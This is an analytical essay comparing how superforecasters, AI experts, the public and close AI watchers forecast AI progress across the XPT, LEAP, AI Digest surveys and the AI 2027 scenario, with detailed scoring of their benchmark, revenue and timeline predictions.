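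The groups differed in the same way on a question about the cost of the largest AI experiment. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with those of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Superforecasters put near-term spending at $35 million, while the experts (here including those who did not specialize in AI) put it at $60 million, the same as Epoch. Epoch's range for annual growth after that was 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters' figures implied 6% to 11% and the experts' 6% to 20%.

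On this question, the experts started much higher than the superforecasters, and the discussion led them to lower their forecasts. The superforecasters raised theirs only a little. One argument for a low figure was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Judged by Epoch's figures, the experts moved in the wrong direction, but those figures are estimates rather than a scored outcome, so they can't settle who was right.

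### How far the AI results favor the experts

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable one view made an outcome than another view did. For MATH it is 21.4 / 9.3, or about 2.3. If the four AI questions were independent, we could multiply their ratios:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

Someone who initially thought the two groups' views of AI progress were equally likely to be right would then favor the experts' view by 65 to 1, a probability of more than 98%.

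That is far too strong, most obviously because the questions are not independent. Suppose that either language models improve fast and all four outcomes happen, or they improve slowly and none do. Superforecasters give the fast future a 9.7% chance and experts give it 24.6%. Once the first outcome happens, the other three are certain and add no evidence, so the ratio for all four together is only 2.5 to 1.

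The real questions fell between these extremes. Reading a long story and proving a theorem are different tasks, but the same kind of model did both. The MATH and Olympiad questions were more closely related, since both used competition mathematics problems.

The Olympiad question also has a selection problem. It asked when AI would win gold, so it could resolve by mid-2025 only if that had happened by then. If AI systems had kept failing, the question would have stayed open, and superforecasters would have received no credit in this batch for expecting a later date. Counting such questions only once the event happens favors whoever expected it sooner. Without the Olympiad question, the product falls from 65 to about 17.

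The benchmark probabilities also favor the experts because they measure the chance of a result at least as high as the actual one, which always rewards a higher forecast. For example, if one forecaster expects a score of 80% and another expects 90%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the result is exactly 80%, the first forecaster was right. But the first gave a 50% chance to a score of 80% or more, while the second gave 84%, so the ratio is 1.7 in favor of the forecaster who was wrong.

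A fairer ratio would compare how much probability each group put close to the actual result. If the two groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width, the ratios for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY would shrink to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4, and their product would be a little under 6. This correction is rough because forecasts of a score that can't exceed 100% aren't proper bell curves. Treating the three benchmarks as a single test would instead give a ratio of a little under 2.

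The benchmark results favor the experts' view of AI progress by between about 2 to 1 and 6 to 1, and the Olympiad result strengthens that evidence somewhat. Someone with good prior reasons to trust superforecasters could accept this evidence and still remain unconvinced that the experts were better judges of AI.

The evidence that superforecasters expected too little progress is a bit firmer. All three benchmark results fell in roughly the top fifth of their forecasts. For a well-calibrated forecaster, this would happen about once in 120 tries if the benchmarks were independent, and about once in five if they always moved together. We can't tell from the XPT alone which figure is nearer the truth. But the Hypermind forecasters had also expected too little progress a year earlier, and the superforecasters repeated the mistake after it was public.

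Progress was faster than forecast on all four questions, so the results can't show whether the experts understood language models better or expected fast progress in general.

### Parity overall, a gap on AI

The overall tie is compatible with the gap on AI because only four of the 38 resolved questions were about AI. If the experts were half a standard deviation better on those four, they would need to be only 0.06 standard deviations worse on the other 34 for the averages to be equal. A difference that small would be almost impossible to notice.

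The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some of the other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, but the experts' median forecasts were further from the results. The overall comparison also combines experts from different subjects, so the average could show a tie even if AI specialists were better than superforecasters on AI and climate specialists were worse on climate technology.

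Superforecasters therefore did about as well as experts across the 38 questions as a whole, but that summary is misleading for the questions about AI. For judging forecasts of how capable AI systems will be in two years, the four AI results are more relevant than an average that includes topics such as bioweapons and hydrogen. The overall scores don't help much with the distant future either, since the institute found no clear link between short-run accuracy and people's estimates of long-run risk.

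The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%, though only five AI experts answered, compared with about 30 superforecasters. Other questions cover labor force participation in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These would be more useful than another set of benchmark scores, because AI could keep improving on benchmarks without changing either figure very much.

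## Superforecasters and AI experts on the same panel since 2025

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that puts the same questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first surveys, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did. By spring 2026 much of that difference had disappeared, and on some questions superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. But on most of the capability questions that have an answer, AI has advanced faster than both groups predicted.

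### Who answers, and how

Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, of whom 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on policy. Just over half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters from the IARPA tournament or Good Judgment Open answer the same questions, as do about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had taken part in earlier studies, and the institute reweights the group's answers to match the US population.

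The experts' fields seem to have made little difference, even though more than half of the experts are economists or policy specialists, who may know little about how well next year's models will write code. When the institute compared the four kinds of expert in pairs, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20.

The institute describes LEAP as monthly, though the first eight waves took about eleven months. It plans to continue the survey through 2028. For many quantities, panelists give a median forecast along with 25th and 75th percentiles, so the institute can see how unsure each person is. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their explanations, compared with 25% for experts.

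### Close agreement in the first waves

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most of the early questions. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress, but many of the gaps were small. The median expert thought AI would use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and the median superforecaster 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts.

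Here are some of the medians from that survey and from two later ones, which the institute describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*:

| Forecast | When asked | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales of new US drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | Aug–Sep 2025 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
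| Capacity of very large data centers, end of 2030 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year when three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | Nov–Dec 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Longest software tasks AI can do with 80% success, end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI can do 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | Apr–May 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

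Even in 2025 superforecasters did not always expect the slower future. Their forecast for AI-discovered drugs was nearly double the experts'.

Forecasts varied far more within each group than between the groups. For example, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least a 50% chance of solving or helping to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2030, while another quarter gave it 10% or less. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. The gap between the experts' median and the superforecasters' is typically small by comparison, so it is little help in deciding which individuals to trust.

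### Vote shares reported as probabilities

In its first wave, LEAP described three scenarios for AI progress and asked experts what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the "rapid" scenario and 28% for the "slow" one. This was the wave's most quoted result, but the figures were quoted as the experts' probabilities of rapid and slow progress, which the experts had not given.

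Critics pointed out that an expected share of the vote is not a probability of winning. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance. Suppose "rapid" counts as the outcome only if at least half of the panel chooses it. An average expected share of 23% is then compatible with any probability from zero to 46%. The probability is zero if everyone is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". It is 46% if there is a 46% chance that exactly half the panel chooses it and a 54% chance that nobody does, since 0.46 × 50% = 23%. This range assumes that people reported an average. Someone who reported the most likely vote could have answered 100% while seeing only a 51% chance of a leap so spectacular that the whole panel would choose "rapid".

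The institute accepted the point. By early December 2025, less than a month after publication, it had reworded its report and announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The critics also objected that even the slowest scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers anything slower, and added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This gives people who expected less progress an option, but it also means that people who chose the same scenario could have meant very different amounts of progress. The groups' expected votes can still be compared, since everyone read the same descriptions,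 but the results are a poor guide to how likely anyone thought rapid progress was.

### Mathematics and coding scores

FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. LEAP's question covers Tiers 1 to 3 but not Tier 4, the hardest, on which AI systems were solving fewer than 10% of problems in the summer of 2025. The median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected 90% or more by then.

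AI systems scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). They therefore passed the experts' figure for 2030 at least four years before the end of that year. Superforecasters are unlikely to have done better, because they generally expected a little less progress than the experts. Todd, who is on the panel himself, writes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, and that experts did better but still expected it to be too slow.

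The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, went out of date even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Superforecasters' forecasts were also too low. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which he reports was well above the average in all three groups.

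One reader of the institute's post objected that the score was based on only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total, so the reader thought the advance was smaller than it looked.

The small number of problems does make the score noisy. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and the more models are tested, the more likely one is to get lucky. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. If that was also out of 15, the model solved eight problems, which a 14% model would do less than 0.1% of the time. The size of the leap is therefore uncertain, but the forecast was still wrong.

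### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven problems, and mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help solve it. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

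OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, in September 2026, Todd reports. If the question asks only about a solution, the answer is yes for all three dates, and the experts' medians get these Brier scores:

(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 for 2027, (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 for 2030, and (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 for 2040

The average score is 0.54, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have earned. Since the groups' medians were so similar, superforecasters did about as badly as everyone else. A single early solution settles all three dates, so these are not three separate failures.

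Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities had reasoned from the record of one solution in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another problem within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25), or about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The panel's medians for AI were almost identical. The median panelist may not have used this calculation, but the forecasts implied little chance that AI would solve problems much faster than mathematicians had.

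Others had a procedural reason for low forecasts. Clay's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, so anyone who took the question to require an award would have thought 2027 almost impossible. On that reading, the 10% forecast for 2027 would score an excellent 0.01. The question's headline is about solving a problem, not winning the money, but some forecasters may have given low numbers because they thought an award was required.

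The arguments about capability are easier to judge. Many high forecasters cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive, who thought his company and its mathematician partners were a year or a year and a half from solving one of the Millennium problems. Low forecasters mostly ignored this or discounted it as corporate talk. They argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One mathematician on the panel thought current AI could not do this kind of creative work at all. The high forecasters were right, although OpenAI rather than Google DeepMind published the solution.

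LEAP's forecasts were still much closer than those of the wider AI research community. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

Another forecast, made much nearer the event, in summer 2026, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. That forecast scores 0.90. Alexander attributes it to "top human and AI superforecasters" without naming them, so it can't count against LEAP's superforecasters in particular. A 10% chance spread evenly from September 2025 to the end of 2027 would leave a little over 2% for half a year. The forecasters who gave 5% may therefore have been somewhat more optimistic than LEAP had been, but their estimate was still far too low.

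### The length of task AI can do

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It pays professionals to do software tasks and records their times. Then it runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the system an 80% chance of success.

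A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about three hours, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. A system with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace a programmer for a day. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check, while most jobs depend on context and other people.

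When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters', with almost eight months of the year left. People who answered in the survey's last three days could already have known the result.

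By August METR had not published time horizons for some newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In October Todd thought his forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of the year was on track. If he is right, the experts' and superforecasters' medians will both have been about 2.5 hours too low, far more than the six minutes between them.

METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR needed longer tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the original set. If a year-end figure comes from the new set, part of any difference from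 the May figure could be due to the tasks rather than the models.

### A small study of where the disagreement lies

In a pilot survey around the time of GPT-5's release in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked ten superforecasters and eight experts whether AI would speed up its own development. The measure was effective compute, which combines the computing power behind a model with the savings from better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much to get the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

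Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then gave new estimates, assuming that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

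Taken at face value, most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that good at research, rather than how that would affect the pace of progress. But it is odd that the experts changed their answers so little, unless they already assumed such systems would arrive. With eight people, the median is the average of the middle two answers, so one person can shift it a lot. The experts were also not a cross-section of AI researchers. All had some experience forecasting AI trends, but only one had a doctorate in computer science.

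The groups still disagreed widely about what acceleration would do to the world. In the pilot, both estimated the probability of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when supposing a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took the acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

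Some evidence has since moved toward the experts' view of acceleration. A METR study in November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reports. That would be a smaller speed-up than the pilot asked about, and at only one company. The pilot's two-year period would also have to begin by January 2027 to finish in time, so the superforecasters' 8% could still turn out to be reasonable.

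### Superforecasters catch up with the experts, not with events

LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. It uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity is one of the century (level 8) and agriculture is one of the millennium (level 9). These are the average expected levels among people who answered both times:

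| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by just over half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters ended up about where the experts had been nine months earlier. Participants moved in both directions, with 11% lowering their forecast by more than one level and 15% raising it by that much. But the level that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest for AI rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

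Superforecasters now expected earlier dates than experts on questions about when AI would reach particular capabilities. Their median year for 8-hour tasks at 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. (Panelists were forecasting the probability of a majority, which avoids the confusion over vote shares.) In the XPT, superforecasters had been much more doubtful than AI experts on the question about Nick Bostrom and AGI. The two tournaments had different questions and different experts, so the change can't all be due to superforecasters revising their views.

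Superforecasters' expectations have therefore largely moved close to those of LEAP's experts. It is harder to tell whether their forecasts are as accurate. On the Millennium and time-horizon questions, the two groups' medians were too similar to show which group was more accurate. Where AI did better than expected, it usually exceeded both groups' forecasts by much more than those forecasts differed from each other. The pilot is also a warning that superforecasters can agree with a broad panel of experts and still disagree widely with specialists who forecast AI.

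They may also have underestimated AI progress in their own field, forecasting. ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast, includes a score set by superforecasters. In LEAP's fifth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July 2026 several systems had probably matched it, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

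Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what that parity means. The human score dates from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and updated very little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, because much of their usual accuracy comes with teamwork and revision. The objection matters less for judging the 2028 forecast, which was about when AI would beat that benchmark. AI has matched the benchmark but not yet beaten it, though 2028 now looks too late.

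Revenue has also grown faster than superforecasters expected. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. He also reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%.

The cautious forecasts have been more accurate about the wider economy. Most forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. There is also less evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress on work that computers can't easily check. In METR's November tests, AI models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

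## How people who follow AI closely did over the same period

The forecasts of people who follow AI closely suggest that its rate of improvement could be predicted, at least on benchmarks a year ahead, so unpredictability may not explain why superforecasters and LEAP's experts underestimated it. A survey of 421 such people in the winter of 2024–25 produced good forecasts for several benchmarks, and the scenario *AI 2027*, published that spring, described faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred. But these forecasters were much less accurate about politics, public opinion and revenue.

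### The AI Digest survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025. According to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, it found respondents through Twitter, its mailing list and its own contacts, and let them skip any question.

Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Of the respondents, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI thought the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world.

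Here are their median forecasts for the best score on each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems in Python | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
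| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the AI starts with and 1 is a baseline set by human experts.)

All five median forecasts were closer to the actual scores than a forecast of no change, though that is easy to beat when scores rise this fast. More impressively, the respondents predicted the size of the rise almost exactly on two benchmarks and overestimated it on a third.

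The accuracy of the overall median forecast, 40%, was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. That was already above the median that early respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Their median turned out to be about 30 points too low, while forecasts made after the announcement were about 10 points too high.

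The large miss was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had left and found two likely reasons. Some respondents argued that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The survey's materials probably contributed too, because they gave the best score so far as 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but AI Digest didn't know that at the time. If respondents had expected the same 27-point rise from 45%, their median would have been 72% and the miss half as large.

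Respondents could also give 80% intervals. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, with a low of 70% on Cybench and a high of 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The closeness to 80% is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because everyone was forecasting the same five outcomes and one more surprising result could have lowered the average a lot.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

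The same people did worse on the survey's other questions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had again given them an old starting figure, $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, and many respondents assumed it would double or triple, so even the correct starting figure would have led them to $19.2 billion at most.

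They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Another set of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives these forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. AI Digest had earlier planned to void the CBRN question because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. Without that question, the score is a respectable 0.14.

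AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise for 2026. Their survey closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies. The forecasts run to the end of December, so final scores aren't available yet.

Early signs suggest that some good forecasters have again underestimated how fast AI is progressing. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted at the start of 2026 that by December the best system would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The record was then about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by December. About a month later she published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

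### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might come to automate its own development and far surpass people by the end of 2027. The scenario contains enough dates and figures to check. In February 2026, two of its writers put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, when more data had come in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging.

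Although Lifland and Kokotajlo could have been generous in grading their own predictions, the method they used in February lowered their grade. A plain average of the 15 predictions would have given 75%. They averaged by category instead, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they considered less informative than capabilities.

Accuracy differed a lot between categories. In the scenario, SWE-bench Verified scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so the increase was about a fifth of what was expected. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's time horizons was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 66% of the pace in a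 graph that the writers had shared, which contained an error.

*AI 2027* therefore overestimated progress, while the superforecasters underestimated it, but its error was smaller than some of the worst underestimates. On MATH, progress was more than four times as fast as the Hypermind forecasters had expected in 2021. Comparing their biggest miss with the average error in *AI 2027* exaggerates the difference in skill.

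The scenario's writers chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later, so the scenario was not their central forecast. For example, Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030. The most likely date comes before the median when a forecaster thinks long delays are possible but very early arrival isn't. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario can therefore still match the median.

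Other close observers had also thought 2025 might bring faster AI progress than it did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonably good arguments that by August AI would have a 50% chance of completing eight-hour software tasks. Progress on METR's tasks was instead about 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump.

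Since then the errors have changed direction. By April 2026 coding agents had improved faster than the *AI 2027* writers expected, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The bigger surprise was METR's November estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

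That result is much less certain than a benchmark score. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is roughly right, people accused of hype were too cautious about the development they cared about most.

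### Todd's ranking

In an October 2026 scorecard, Todd ranked several groups by how well they had anticipated the previous 18 months. He put superforecasters and the public last, below AI experts. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly, since what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. He counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

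Todd's scorecard began with a review of his own March 2025 article on whether AGI might arrive by 2030, which included rough figures for where current trends would lead by the end of 2026. In his view, about three of these were on track and three or four were too slow. He then compared his LEAP forecasts with the panel's and added well-known predictions by other people.

This way of choosing forecasts favors people who expected fast progress. He was writing in October 2026, and many of the forecasts he scored were for the end of 2026 or for 2030. As with the XPT's Olympiad question, an early result can show that a forecast was too slow, but no one can tell that a forecast was too fast until its date arrives. For example, Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which he suspects is too high, was still open. Concentrating on mathematics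 and coding also favors people who expected fast progress, because AI has improved quickly in those areas.

The company leaders had a further advantage, because Todd judged the timing of their public remarks loosely, while panelists had given figures for fixed dates. A stricter standard can make the leaders' record look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the loudest public predictions as hits or misses. By August 2026, one of its five settled predictions had come true. The misses included claims by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI about what AI would do by or during 2025. Five predictions is a very small sample, and choosing the loudest ones selects for exaggeration. Still, the site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd's scorecard treats it as a modest error.

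Some of Todd's own examples don't fit his ranking either. The superforecasters' median forecast of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 was slightly higher than the experts'. Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, lower than the LEAP median of about 10%, so he did a little worse on that question than the superforecasters, whom he ranks below himself.

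The misses on mathematics and coding were large and in the same direction, so these details don't affect the claim that most people underestimated AI in those areas. The ranking of the groups is much less certain.

### Benchmarks and the work inside companies

Good forecasts of benchmark scores might still give a poor idea of what AI can do. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has happened. He took internal OpenAI and Google data on the length of real tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, and compared them with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

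Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives about 12 minutes of human work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026), which claims the company had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of the apparent conflict is about reliability. A system that can do some tasks lasting days may fail at many short ones. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November data, agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running AI models.

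The largest ratios also depend on extrapolation. METR measured three hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview in May, which is 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times. Newer models have no doubt improved on three hours, so 15 is probably too low. Internal figures have problems too. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks in company records may be impossible. If one task in ten were impossible, AI would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five were impossible, it would have to succeed on all the others.

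Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. If company tasks behave similarly, short time horizons can also be misleading because a small gain in reliability could turn a 10-minute horizon into a 30-minute one, cutting Naam's ratios by two thirds.

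The level of METR's time horizons is also uncertain, but not by enough to explain a gap this large. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

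Naam's evidence on growth is more worrying than his ratios for people who extrapolate benchmark trends. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would only delay the predicted effects, but a widening gap would make benchmark trends a poor guide to when they arrive. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or the benchmark trend implied, though four months at one company can't establish a long-run rate.

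This counts against inferring from benchmark scores, as *AI 2027* does, that AI will soon do most AI research. It doesn't change whether forecasts of the scores themselves were correct.

### Politics, culture and the economy

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that AI watchers owe their reputation to technical forecasts and do much worse on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture. The main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots and then agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifted people's political views and an internet divided into ideological blocs. He has since said that he was basically wrong about propaganda and probably wrong about persuasion, and the divided internet never appeared.

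*AI 2027* made similar errors. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Among the measures its writers had graded by August, their largest error was overestimating how prominent AI would be among the public's concerns. AI Digest's respondents had also overestimated this.

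Nardo's examples come mostly from works that Kokotajlo wrote or helped to write, so they are weak evidence about people who follow AI closely in general. The 2021 essay also became famous because so much of it came true, while many less accurate essays from that year are no longer read. But the AI Digest survey, which covered several hundred people who weren't known for accurate predictions, supports part of the argument.

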